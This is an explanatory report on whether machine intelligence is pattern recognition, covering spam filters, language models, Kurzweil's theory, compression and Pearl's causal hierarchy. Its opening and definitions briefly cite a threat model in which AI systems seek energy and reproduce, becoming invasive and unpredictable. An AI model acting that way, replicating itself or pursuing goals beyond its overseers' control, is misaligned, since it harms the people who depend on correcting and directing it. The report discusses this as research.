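# Is machine intelligence pattern recognition, and is it separate from agency and life?

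## What do pattern recognition, intelligence, agency and life mean here?

Machine intelligence is the ability of computer systems to solve problems that people solve by thinking, such as translating a letter or proving a theorem. Researchers disagree about what this ability consists of. One view is that it is finding patterns, in both machines and brains. Researchers also disagree about whether an intelligent machine would have to have aims of its own, be alive, or reproduce as living things do.

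The two disagreements meet in a common exchange. One person holds that a program which answers questions is intelligent because it has found the patterns in a great mass of text. Another replies that people who fear such a program are also assuming that it would want things and multiply. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) make a claim similar to the first in *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook on language technology: "Classification lies at the heart of both human and machine intelligence". The second remark resembles a question that De Angelis, Hossaini and colleagues (2019) discussed in *Future Threats*, whether the danger lies in machines' potential for agency rather than in their intelligence. Hossaini (2025) later argued in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that machines which seek energy and reproduce could become invasive and unpredictable while still far less capable than a superintelligence.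 Whether the two people contradict each other depends on what they mean by their words.

### Pattern recognition in the narrow sense

In the narrow sense, pattern recognition means using regularities found in past examples to assign a new input to a category or predict what comes next. A simple spam filter, for example, might use only two features of a message, how often the word "prize" occurs and how often the word "meeting" occurs. Each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts and in which direction. Suppose "prize" has a weight of 2, "meeting" has a weight of −1, and any message scoring above a threshold of 1 goes to the spam folder.

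| Message | "prize" | "meeting" | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim your prize! A prize awaits you | 2 | 0 | (2 × 2) − (1 × 0) = 4 | spam |
| You have won a prize | 1 | 0 | (2 × 1) − (1 × 0) = 2 | spam |
| The meeting is now at noon | 0 | 1 | (2 × 0) − (1 × 1) = −1 | not spam |
| Bring the prize list from the last meeting to Friday's meeting | 1 | 2 | (2 × 1) − (1 × 2) = 0 | not spam |

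Suppose the filter receives a new message: "Your prize is ready. No meeting needed, collect your prize today." It contains "prize" twice and "meeting" once, so it scores (2 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 3 and goes to the spam folder. This is correct, even though the filter has never processed the message before. But the filter also sends a friend's message, "Guess who won a prize", to spam, because it scores 2. The filter doesn't represent what a prize is or why a stranger would offer one.

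In practice, a program learns the weights from labelled examples. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their textbook, describe a standard method called logistic regression. It first turns the score into a probability by subtracting the threshold to get a number z, then computing 1/(1 + e^−z). For the new message, z is 3 − 1 = 2, so the probability of spam is 0.88. A message exactly on the threshold gets 0.5, so a message scores above the threshold exactly when it is more likely to be spam than not.

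Learning can start with every weight at zero, when every message gets a probability of 0.5. For each example, the program subtracts its estimate from the right answer (1 for spam, 0 for not), multiplies the difference by the feature's count and a small step size, and adds the result to the feature's weight. The first message in the table is spam, so the difference is 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on "prize" rises by 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.1, and the weight on "meeting" stays at zero because the word did not occur. The program also adjusts the threshold slightly by the same rule. Over many messages, these adjustments produce weights that separate spam from other messages about as well as two word counts can.

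Even a spam filter this simple can respond to combinations of words. Teaching slides from UMass Amherst describe a filter with a weight of −1 for "nigerian", −1 for "prince" and 4 for the phrase "nigerian prince". An email containing the phrase once scores −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, while one that contains "prince" once but not "nigerian" scores −1. The filter's designer had to think of using the phrase as a feature. Modern neural networks learn their own features from the data, which accounts for much of the difference between them and the spam filter.

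Next-word prediction is the same kind of operation with more categories. Each word in the vocabulary is a category, and the program assigns the text so far to one of them. It computes a score for every word, raises e to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to one. With two categories, one of them fixed at a score of zero, this is the spam formula. For the context "so long and thanks for", Jurafsky and Martin show a model giving a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To write, the program draws a word according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new ones. If it appends "all", for example, "the" then gets 0.77.

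Course notes from the University of Toronto's *How Large Language Models Work* compare this with a network that recognises faces. In both cases, training uses inputs paired with known answers. For text, the answer is the next word, so "To be or" is paired with "not". The comparison holds for the task but leaves open what happens between input and output. The spam filter does two multiplications and an addition, while a large language model passes its input through billions of learned numbers. Given the words "The square root of 4 is", a system might produce the same "2" either because that string was common in its training text or because training had built something in it that computes square roots.

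### The broad sense, and how the two get mixed up

In the broad sense, pattern recognition means finding and using any regularity, including causal laws, rules and plans. Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses counts, and so does a plumber's knowledge that closing one valve will raise the pressure behind it. By this definition, it is hard to name any successful thinking that is not pattern recognition. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) concede that if patterns at any level of abstraction count, essentially everything they discuss about their experiments on language models is pattern matching. They think the useful question is which kinds of pattern a model learns, and they see no sharp line between concrete patterns ("this word tends to follow that one") and abstract ones.

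Critics of language models usually have the narrow sense in mind. Højer's *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) contrasts "statistical pattern matchers" with genuine reasoners, and *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) sets pattern matching against flexible reasoning. Enthusiasts often have the broad sense in mind. Some arguments confuse the two, such as "All intelligence is pattern recognition; this program recognises patterns; so this program is intelligent." The first premise is plausible only in the broad sense, but the evidence for the second often supports only the narrow one. By that reasoning, the two-word spam filter would be intelligent. Dismissive arguments make the reverse mistake when they conclude that a program can have found only shallow regularities because its task is to predict the next word. A system can do a narrow task by broad means. For example, predicting the last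 line of a proof is easier for a system that can follow the proof. Experiments are needed to tell whether a given system works this way.

### Language models and language-model agents

A language model is a neural network (a web of simple units that multiply and add numbers) trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and usually trained further to answer and to reason. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion numbers learned from more than 15 trillion tokens. Jurafsky and Martin describe four stages of training. The first, on text from the web, produces a model that continues a passage plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. When researchers told an early model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old". Developers therefore train the model next on instructions paired with good responses, then on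 pairs of responses in which a person or another model has marked the better one, and lastly on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, where correct responses are rewarded. The model still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but the later stages have shifted those probabilities away from what a web page would most likely contain and towards responses that were preferred or correct. "Next-word predictor" therefore describes the form of the model's output better than it describes the full aims of its training.

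A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that its outputs become actions and it receives the results as further text. It might search the web, check a calendar or order supplies. Turning a language model into an agent requires only a small technical change, in which developers add a set of actions to the tokens the model can generate. The industry calls these systems "agents", but that doesn't establish whether they have agency. *Position* (2025), which opposes treating them as normal agents, argues that they struggle to meet the criteria for agency, whichever criteria are used.

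### Working definitions

As a working definition, intelligence is the ability to solve a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, regardless of who set them. Someone who moves to a foreign city and within a month has worked out the buses, the tax form and the unreliable boiler is showing intelligence in this sense. Other definitions require more. For example, *2006* (Schmidhuber, 2007), a survey of the history and prospects of AI, defines intelligence in terms of a robot that acts to maximise its future reward, which makes having a goal part of the definition.

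Agency is acting on an environment in pursuit of goals. A cat stalking a bird has agency because it pursues the same goal by a new route when the bird hops to another branch. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) similarly associates agency with adapting robustly across a range of environments in pursuit of coherent goals, which makes agency a matter of degree.

Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts, or sets its goals, without outside direction. A robot vacuum cleaner has a good deal of autonomy in its actions, because it finds its own way round the furniture, but none in its goals, because it cannot decide that the carpet is clean enough and do something else. When people call an AI system autonomous, they mostly mean that it acts without direction, while the fear in the opening exchange, that the machine would want things, is more about it setting its own goals.

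Self-replication is a system's production of further systems like itself that can do the same, given a suitable environment. Yeast does this in a bowl of dough, but a photocopier does not, because it copies pages and not photocopiers. Without the condition about the environment, nothing would qualify. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that viruses need a host to supply the whole machinery of copying, and that human beings need a mate and amino acids they cannot make. Schmidhuber asked whether cars are alive. Cars multiply and change from one model to the next, and he argued that the factories and mines they need are no different in principle from the complex surroundings an animal needs. One could reply that the people in the factory do the producing, not the car, so whether cars self-replicate depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

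Life is the hardest of these words to define, and Hintze counts five families of definition with no agreement among them. This report treats a living thing as one that keeps itself going with energy from its surroundings and belongs to a population capable of Darwinian evolution, meaning change through reproduction, inherited variation and differences in reproductive success. An oak tree qualifies, and so does a mule, which cannot breed but comes from populations that do. Everyday usage is looser. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) uses a dictionary definition based on growth, reproduction, functional activity and continual change, and counts an AI system's gain in capabilities as growth and the cloning of models as reproduction. Readings this broad would make a lot of software seem alive.

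### Three ways for two properties to be separate

The second person in the exchange holds that wanting and multiplying are separate from intelligence. "Separate" could mean any of three things here, which height and weight can illustrate. Height and weight are separate by definition, because neither is part of the other's definition. They are also separate in fact, because some people are tall and light and others are short and heavy. But they are not separate in practice, because a child who grows taller nearly always gets heavier too.

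Separation by definition is the easiest kind to establish and the least informative, because we learn nothing about actual machines by choosing a definition. Under the working definitions, intelligence includes neither agency nor life. Schmidhuber's definition of intelligence includes the pursuit of reward, so anyone who adopts it cannot call intelligence and goals separate by definition.

To show that two properties are separate in fact, we need an example of something that has one and lacks the other. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) gives the examples of bacteria and the Venus flytrap, whose behaviour serves biological objectives although nobody would credit them with much intelligence. These examples are evidence that agency and life can each exist without intelligence, but they leave open whether intelligence can exist without agency or life. To show that intelligence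 can exist without agency, we would need a capable problem-solver that pursues nothing. On life, Hintze reports De Collibus's argument that living systems evolved intelligence as a tool for staying alive, so a language model's fluency is no sign that it is alive. Hintze accepts this but still thinks experiments could show a language model to be alive on other grounds.

Separation in practice means that making a system more intelligent does not tend to make it more of an agent or more able to reproduce. No definition can establish this, and a single example is weak evidence, just as one light tall man does not disprove that taller people tend to weigh more. The evidence must come from how engineers build and train systems, what their customers ask for, and how much extra work each further property takes. Later claims about separateness fall under these three senses, and an argument that succeeds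 in one often fails in another. For example, the second person in the exchange may be right that wanting and reproducing are not part of what "intelligent" means, but the developers of an intelligent program may still give it a goal and a set of tools a week later.

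## Why do some researchers say that intelligence is pattern recognition?

The best-known version of the claim is Ray Kurzweil's pattern recognition theory of mind, which is about the human brain. Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed machines that read print and transcribe speech, argued in *How to Create a Mind* (2012) that the brain has one basic mechanism for recognising, remembering and predicting patterns, and that hundreds of millions of copies of it account for the diversity of human thinking. Other researchers reach a similar conclusion from mathematics, without making claims about neurons. They treat intelligence as prediction, and predicting data well is the same thing as compressing it.

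### Kurzweil's hierarchy of recognisers

Kurzweil's theory concerns the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, which he holds responsible for perception, memory and critical thinking. In O'Keefe's interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (2013), Kurzweil described the neocortex as a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and all of them run the same algorithm. They form a hierarchy, in which the outputs of lower modules are the inputs of higher ones.

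Each recogniser works much like the spam filter described earlier, and fires when its weighted inputs reach a threshold. The spam filter has no counterpart, however, to the signals that travel back down the hierarchy. When a higher recogniser has received most of its pattern, it sends a signal down that makes the missing piece easier to recognise. The philosopher Colin McGinn explained this with the word "APPLE" in a review for The New York Review of Books, part of which appears in Berfrois' *Mind Out*. Suppose someone reads the word in capitals, and the last letter is so faint that only its upright and its middle bar are visible. With invented numbers, the steps would be these:

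1. Recognisers at the lowest level fire in response to single strokes, such as uprights, horizontal bars, slanting lines and loops.
2. Their outputs go to the letter recognisers. Two slanting lines that meet at a point, plus a bar, set off the recogniser for A. An upright and a loop set off P, twice, and an upright with a bar at its foot sets off L.
3. The recogniser for E has four inputs, an upright and three bars, each with a weight of 1. Its threshold is 3. The faint letter supplies two strokes, so the score is 2 and the recogniser stays silent.
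4. The recogniser for the whole word APPLE has now received four of its five letters. It sends a signal down that lowers the threshold for E from 3 to 2. The score of 2 is now enough, and E fires.
5. APPLE now has all five letters and fires too. Its output can go on to recognisers for phrases, such as "apple pie".

The recogniser for APPLY has received the same four letters, so it also lowers the threshold for Y to 2. But a Y consists of an upright and two slanting arms, and only the upright matches the faint letter, so Y scores 1 and does not fire. If the same two strokes had appeared alone, no letter would have fired, because they could equally well belong to an F or an H. A strong enough expectation can also lead to recognising a letter that isn't there, as happens when people proofread their own writing.

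Some evidence supports the fourth step. People perceive a letter more accurately inside a word than on its own, which *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* cites as an example of how well people perceive higher-order patterns. We would expect this if recognising a word helped people to recognise its letters. But it doesn't establish that signals travel down to letter recognisers, because a reader might instead combine faint evidence about the letter with knowledge of spelling at a later stage.

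### From reading a word to thinking in general

Kurzweil also claims that remembering, planning and inventing work in the same way as reading. One of his reasons is that the neocortex has a highly repetitive structure. Another is that one region can take over the job of another, which suggests that all regions work on the same principles. He also thinks that memories are sequences of patterns, because people who can easily recite the alphabet struggle to recite it backwards.

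These reasons support a weaker claim than Kurzweil's conclusion. Of two computers with identical chips, one can run a chess program while the other runs a payroll program, so regions of the neocortex with the same repetitive structure could also run different algorithms. When one region takes over from another, this shows that it can take on a new job, but not that it does so by recognising patterns. Kurzweil also compared the neocortex with the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate shape that comes from applying the formula Z = Z² + C repeatedly. The comparison is a good reason not to rule out a simple theory of thinking, but it doesn't favour any particular one.

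Kurzweil also used the theory to defend machines. In 2011 Watson, a question-answering program from IBM, beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and some observers denied that it understood the questions because it was only doing statistical analysis. In *How to Create a Mind* Kurzweil replied that the neocortex uses very similar mathematics, so if statistical analysis is not true understanding, humans have no understanding either. His reply depends on that premise about the neocortex, which Joe Herbert, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, rejected in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*. Herbert wrote that computers and brains may both recognise patterns, but they do it differently. If Herbert is right, one could still make the more modest reply that a machine might understand by other means, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

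The neuroscientist Mark Mattson (2014) came to a similar view from the study of evolution in *Superior pattern processing is the essence of the evolved human brain*. He pointed out that human brains have the same main cell types and chemical messengers as mouse brains. During human evolution, the brain changed mostly in size as the cerebral cortex expanded, especially at the front. He concluded that people owe their superior intellect solely or largely to having more neurons and connections for processing patterns, an activity they share with other animals.

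In one experiment Mattson cited, researchers recorded about 200 neurons in the hippocampus, which rats and people use to find their way, while rats foraged for food. Many of these neurons normally fire only when the rat is in a particular place, but before a rat set off, they fired in a sequence that traced the path from where it was to where it remembered the food. Mattson took this as evidence that rats can picture a place they are not in. A brain with far more cortex might be able to picture next year's harvest in the same way.

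The argument is weakest where it infers that brains with similar parts work in similar ways, since a larger network of the same cells might do something different in kind. Mattson also defines pattern processing very broadly, to include patterns the brain invents as well as those it perceives, and their use in making decisions and communicating. This is pattern recognition in the broad sense, and a critic could object that it excludes nothing. Kurzweil's claim is more interesting because it could more easily be wrong. He holds that individual recognisers, which do pattern recognition in the narrow sense, can together find regularities of every kind if there are enough of them in a deep enough hierarchy.

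### Does the theory cover more than perception?

McGinn's main objection was that recognition belongs to perception and not to mental activity in general. We recognise faces and tunes, but we also calculate, imagine, intend, talk silently to ourselves, feel pain and fall into moods. McGinn thought none of this had anything to do with recognising patterns.

Kurzweil has a reply for some of these. Since signals travel down the hierarchy as well as up, imagining an apple could consist of running the same recognisers from the idea down to the shapes. In *Pattern activation/recognition theory of mind*, du Castel (2015) developed a similar idea, arguing that drawing a circle and recognising one involve the same pattern, so one mechanism should serve for both. He wrote small sets of rules in which each step either recognises something or does something. One set searches for an object and describes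 it once found. Du Castel thought Kurzweil had needlessly left action out of his model, because the statistical method Kurzweil favoured, the hierarchical hidden Markov model, can produce sequences as well as recognise them. Du Castel's prototype shows that such a system can be programmed, but he left it to future tests to determine whether brains work this way.

Reasoning is harder to describe as pattern recognition. In *How to Make a Mind*, an extract from his book, Kurzweil (2013) sketched how he would build an artificial mind, with a good deal in it besides pattern recognisers. One module continually checks stored ideas for contradictions and searches for ways to resolve them. Another takes open questions in one field and looks for answers in others. For structured thought, the system steps through several lists at once, such as the conditions a solution has to meet. Kurzweil also wanted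 to include the exact calculation that ordinary computers are good at. His example was Wolfram|Alpha, a program that can compute how many primes there are below a million (78,498).

Du Castel objected to the extra modules. He argued that consistency is a pattern among patterns, so a unified theory should handle it with the same mechanism as everything else. This keeps the theory unified only by stretching "pattern" to cover logical relations, and McGinn could fairly reply that he meant something narrower. Kurzweil could answer that the checking module is an improvement on the brain, not a part of it. He thinks people can calmly hold inconsistent beliefs because they have no such module. But people sometimes notice a contradiction and work out which belief to give up, and he would still have to explain how recognisers do that.

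Pains and moods matter less if the claim is only about intelligence, since someone in a bad mood can still do a crossword. But Kurzweil can't give this reply, because he offered a theory of mind and told O'Keefe that humour and love are among "the cutting edges of human intelligence". He says human goals come from pleasure and fear centres that people inherited from an older part of the brain, not from the recognisers. He also says the builders of an artificial brain would have to give it a purpose, as Watson's builders gave it the goal of answering quiz questions. So the most prominent defender of the pattern account agrees with the second person in the opening exchange that recognising patterns does not by itself produce wants.

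McGinn also objected to the word "recogniser" because he thought that people recognise things, whereas bundles of neurons merely fire. Prospect's *Delusions of a "besotted technophile"* (2013) made the same complaint about Kurzweil's habit of describing groups of neurons as if they considered their inputs and formed expectations. Herbert replied in his letter that assemblies of neurons do recognise, read and understand, and that the brain generates the mind as wings enable flight. McGinn answered that the bird does the flying, even though its wings enable it to.

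McGinn may be right about the word, but the theory barely depends on it. We can describe the fourth step in the reading of APPLE as a fall in a threshold, without mentioning expectation, and the theory makes the same predictions. In his reply to Herbert, McGinn made the more radical claim that all information is information to some conscious agent. If that is true, an unconscious machine doesn't process information in its own right. It could still solve problems, though, which is all that the working definition of intelligence requires.

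Edward Feser, a philosopher who draws on Aristotle and Aquinas, argued that pattern recognisers can't supply concepts. In First Things' *Kurzweil's Phantasms* he wrote that a mental picture of a triangle always has some particular shape, while the concept covers every triangle. Similarly, a module that responds to PEAR could represent the fruit, the word, or some shapes that look like the word, and nothing in the module settles which. An obvious answer is that its connections settle it, because a module that also responds to the taste of pears and helps to set off reaching and biting represents the fruit. Feser replies that any system of material processes allows more than one interpretation, however many connections we add. If this argument works, it also applies to neurons. Feser accepts that and concludes that abstract thought is not a process in the brain. Anyone who thinks that brains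 do the thinking has to reject a step in the argument, most likely the claim that connections can't settle what a module represents.

### Can anyone test it?

Gary Marcus, a psychologist then at New York University, objected more to the vagueness of Kurzweil's theory than to what it leaves out. In a 2012 review for The New Yorker, *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, he argued that such a theory needs a working computer model to prove it, and that machines with a similar design had often performed poorly. He also denied that the theory was new. The neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, was similar in spirit, and Jeff Hawkins, who sees intelligence as a learned model of the world, had proposed something even closer. In an interview with Danaylov (2012), *Gary Marcus on AI*, Marcus discussed his view that the mind is a kluge, meaning a clumsy assembly of makeshift parts. Such a mind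 would be unlikely to run on one algorithm.

The point about poor performance is now out of date. In the autumn of 2012, just as the book was coming out, a layered neural network called AlexNet won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher who equates intelligence with prediction, explains in Antikythera's *Learning* how networks of this general type work. Each layer combines the features the layer below found, and higher layers respond less and less to changes in angle and background, so a network can learn to detect bananas in any position.

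Hierarchies of learned recognisers therefore work, at least for perception. The successful ones were neural networks, which Kurzweil had thought unpromising. He preferred hidden Markov models and would have tuned them with genetic algorithms, programs that breed and select candidate solutions. The success of neural networks also doesn't show that the brain works in the same way. To test Kurzweil's theory of the brain, neuroscientists would need to look for something it rules out, such as two regions of the neocortex that learn by different rules, and Kurzweil would have to agree beforehand that such a finding would count against the theory.

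### Prediction as compression

Marcus's demand for a test is easier to meet if we ignore neurons and measure only how well a system predicts. We can do this with information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. If a predictor gives probability p to the symbol that occurs next, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits (binary digits) to record that symbol. A symbol given a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one given a probability of 1/8 takes 3.

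Without prediction, each symbol in a message of 100 binary symbols has a probability of 0.5 and takes 1 bit to encode, so the message takes 100 bits. If a predictor gives the actual symbol a probability of 0.9 each time, each symbol takes −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.152 bits, and the whole message takes about 15.2 bits.

A sender can't transmit 0.152 of a binary digit, so it encodes the whole message at once. The sender and receiver run the same predictor. The sender divides the line from 0 to 1 in proportion to the predicted probabilities and keeps the part that belongs to the first symbol. It then divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. After 100 symbols, each predicted with probability 0.9, the remaining part is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0000266, wide. A 16-digit binary fraction is enough to specify a point inside it. The receiver makes the same divisions and recovers the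 message from that point.

Real predictors are sometimes wrong, and it matters how confident they were. The table gives the encoded length of two messages under three predictors, each of which gives the symbol 1 a fixed probability.

| Probability given to "1" | Message of 100 ones | Message of 90 ones and 10 zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 0.9 | 15.2 bits | 46.9 bits |
| 0.99 | 1.4 bits | 67.7 bits |

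With the most confident predictor, each zero in the mixed message takes −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, to encode, which more than cancels the bits saved on the ones. The encoded message is shortest when the predictor's probabilities match the actual frequencies.

Language models train on this same quantity. In the earlier example, "so long and thanks for", the likely next word "all" (probability 0.44) takes 1.2 bits to encode, and the unlikely "that" (0.08) takes 3.6. The first stage of training adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the average number of bits, so a model that is learning to predict text is also learning to compress it.

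Prediction is linked to intelligence because a system that understands what it is predicting can do better than one that only memorises. Imagine a file of 810,000 lines that lists the products of all pairs of three-digit numbers, such as "412 × 305 = 125660". Memorising some of the lines gives a predictor little help with the rest. A predictor that can multiply gives nearly all the probability to the right digits, so encoding them takes almost no extra space, and the rule for multiplying takes up far less space than the list. Text from the web contains sums, chess games, court judgments and lovers' quarrels. To predict all of it well, a system would seem to need some grasp of numbers, chess, law and jealousy.

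But prediction doesn't always require this much. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, designed a machine of wheels and pulleys that predicted the tides at a port by adding up a few regular oscillations. Its operators set the size and timing of each oscillation from the port's past records. The machine predicted well even though no part of it represented water or gravity. A new breakwater could have made its predictions wrong until someone collected new records, whereas a model of how water moves around the harbour could have been used to calculate the change. Such shortcuts are less useful when the data is varied, because each port needs its own settings while the same physics applies to all of them. This is why defenders of the prediction account emphasize variety.

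Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, gave the idea an exact form in the 1960s. His ideal predictor uses every computer program whose output begins with the data so far. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight, and the prediction is a weighted vote among the programs. After 010101010101, the short program "keep printing 01" outweighs the longer ones that print those twelve symbols and then do something else. No computer can carry out the whole procedure, because no general method can determine what every program will eventually print.

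Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, later turned Solomonoff's predictor into AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, by adding actions and a reward to maximise. The predictor itself works without a reward. In 2006 Hutter founded a prize for compressing an extract from Wikipedia because he believed that better compression would require more intelligence.

Grégoire Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used large language models to compress data. Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion learned numbers, was trained mainly on text, yet it compressed pieces of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16.4%. PNG, an image format, reached 58.5% on the photographs, and FLAC, an audio format, reached 30.3% on the speech. Something the model learned from text evidently helped it compress very different data. But these figures leave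 out the size of the model. At two bytes per number, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test used about one gigabyte of data, so the model and the compressed files together are much larger than the original files.

Some researchers have applied the compression account to the brain. *Information Compression, Multiple Alignment, and the Representation and Processing of Knowledge* treats many aspects of perception and cognition as compression, done by finding patterns that match and merging them. For example, someone who meets the same dog every morning can store one record of the dog and a few differences, instead of a new record each time. The paper presents its account of how neurons would do this as tentative and partial.

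An ordinary zip program also compresses text, and nobody calls it intelligent. Defenders can answer that their claim is about degree, and that a zip program compresses text much less well than a language model does. A harder objection for them to answer is that every bit adds equally to code length. One wrong sign in a long proof might change the total by a few bits in many thousands, even though it makes the proof worthless. Two systems that compress text almost equally well on average could therefore differ greatly in the problems they can solve.

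### Analogy

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, holds that the core of thinking is analogy, by which he means seeing that two different situations are alike in some important way. He and Melanie Mitchell studied analogy with puzzles about strings of letters. If *abc* changes to *abd*, what should *ijk* change to? Most people say *ijl*, because they see the change as replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. "Replace the last letter with *d*" also fits the example exactly, but most people find its answer, *ijd*, silly.

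In a harder puzzle, the solver must decide what *mrrjjj* should change to. One answer is *mrrkkk*, which treats each group of identical letters as a single letter. But the lengths of the groups (one, two and three) also form a sequence, as the letters in *abc* do. Someone who notices this can answer *mrrjjjj*, with a fourth *j*. The solver has to discover, without being told, that length matters.

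Hofstadter thinks everyday classification works the same way. In his view, we call an unfamiliar object a chair, or a piece of news a scandal, because we see how it resembles earlier cases. If he is right, sorting inputs into categories and finding a deep resemblance between two theories are the same activity at different levels of abstraction, and there is no sharp boundary between the narrow and broad senses of pattern recognition.

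Kurzweil takes a similar view when he calls knowledge "entirely metaphorical", because a pattern from one field can provide a solution in another. He compares evolution with a gas in an open beaker. The molecules move at random, yet nearly all of them eventually leave, and he suggests that this helps us understand how evolution, which also has no direction, could arrive at intelligence. The analogy makes it easier to accept that an aimless process can have a predictable result. But the molecules don't reproduce or undergo natural selection, so nobody could infer from the gas that evolution would favour intelligence. To find that out, someone has to examine how evolution differs from the gas. If analogy is the core of all thinking, that examination must also consist largely of analogies, which is much harder to believe of a proof or a calculation than of a first hunch.

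## What might thinking need besides recognising patterns?

Kurzweil's design for an artificial mind included modules for finding contradictions and for exact calculation, so even he thought a good mind could benefit from more than recognisers. His critics have named four abilities that they think recognition cannot supply: knowing what causes what, building a model of the world, combining familiar parts in new ways, and looking ahead. Defenders of the pattern account usually reply that a system can learn these abilities from examples.

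### Knowing what causes what

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, won the Turing Award largely for teaching machines to reason with probabilities, and then became a leading critic of machines that do only that. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorted questions into three levels:

- **Association** asks what seeing one thing tells us about another. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, and a shop can learn this from its sales records. The notation is P(y | x), the probability of y among the cases where we observe x.
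- **Intervention** asks what would happen if someone acted. What would the shop sell if it doubled its prices? The notation is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone sets x, whatever would otherwise have determined it.
- **Counterfactual** questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. My headache has gone, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

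The first two levels are easy to distinguish. A falling barometer is associated with storms, but pushing the needle down won't cause one. Pearl held that nobody can answer a question at one level without information from that level or a higher one, however much data they have. Machine learning adjusts a system's numbers to fit observed data, so he placed nearly all of it at the level of association. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he called the achievements of deep learning "just curve fitting", or finding the line that passes closest to a set of points. He added that he was impressed by how many problems this had solved.

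Some figures from medicine show why he thought it was not enough. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A was open surgery. Treatment B was percutaneous nephrolithotomy, in which the surgeon reaches the stone through a small puncture in the back. A treatment succeeded if, three months later, the stones were gone or measured less than 2 mm. *Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) gives the results by stone size.

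| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones (under 2 cm) | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All stones | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A did better than B on both small and large stones, yet B did better overall. This is because large stones are harder to treat, and three quarters of A's patients had them, compared with fewer than a quarter of B's.

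Most people who learn this would choose A. They reason that the size of the stone influenced which treatment a patient got, so B's total looks good because B got more of the easier cases. We can correct for this by comparing the treatments on the same mix of patients. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones. On that mix, A would succeed in 0.51 × 93.1 + 0.49 × 73.0 = 83.3% of cases, and B in 0.51 × 86.7 + 0.49 × 68.8 = 77.9%. *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights the figures the same way and also favours A.

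The same numbers could come from a different situation, in which A and B are drugs that doctors give out at random and the first two rows are patients whose blood pressure was low or high a week later. Drug B left 270 of its 350 patients with low blood pressure, and drug A only 87. If low blood pressure helps people recover, then lowering it is how B works, and comparing only patients with the same blood pressure leaves out B's main benefit. The bottom row is now the right comparison, and B is the better choice. *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (Pearl, 2013) uses blood pressure to make the same point, and explains that both causal stories can produce exactly the same data. A program that received only the numbers would therefore need an assumption about what affects what, even if it had data from more patients.

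The usual assumption about the kidney stones could also be wrong. If the best surgeons mostly performed open surgery, some of A's advantage within each row might be due to the surgeons rather than the treatment. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a proof that neither data nor causal assumptions alone are enough to determine the effects of interventions.

Counterfactual questions need still more. One such question is whether A would have cured a patient with a large stone for whom B failed. Suppose the percentages for large stones came from a perfect randomised trial, so that out of 100 patients with large stones, A would cure 73 and B would cure 69. A might cure everyone B cures plus 4 of B's 31 failures. Or it might cure all 31 failures and only 42 of the patients B cures, which also adds up to 73. The chance that A would have cured this patient could therefore be anywhere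 from about 13% to 100%. A larger trial wouldn't narrow that range; doing so would require knowing more about how the treatments work.

### Learning causes from books and from experiments

Pearl's argument assumes that a system's data consists of observations of the world. But a language model learns from text that people wrote, including reports of experiments. Someone who has never met a patient can learn about the effect of an intervention by reading that a drug lowered blood pressure in a randomised trial.

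Pearl has accepted this. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, an interview by Mackenzie (2023), he said that he had to reconsider his proof and that the restrictions no longer hold when the data is text. He had asked ChatGPT whether a prisoner shot by two soldiers on their captain's signal would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, it correctly answered that the second soldier's shot would have killed him anyway. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that models such as GPT-4 falsified Pearl's criticism of AI, although his theory of causation is still valuable. Some researchers still make the stricter claim. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls current language models "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". The proof works only if the text contains no information about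 interventions, but medical journals contain a great deal of it.

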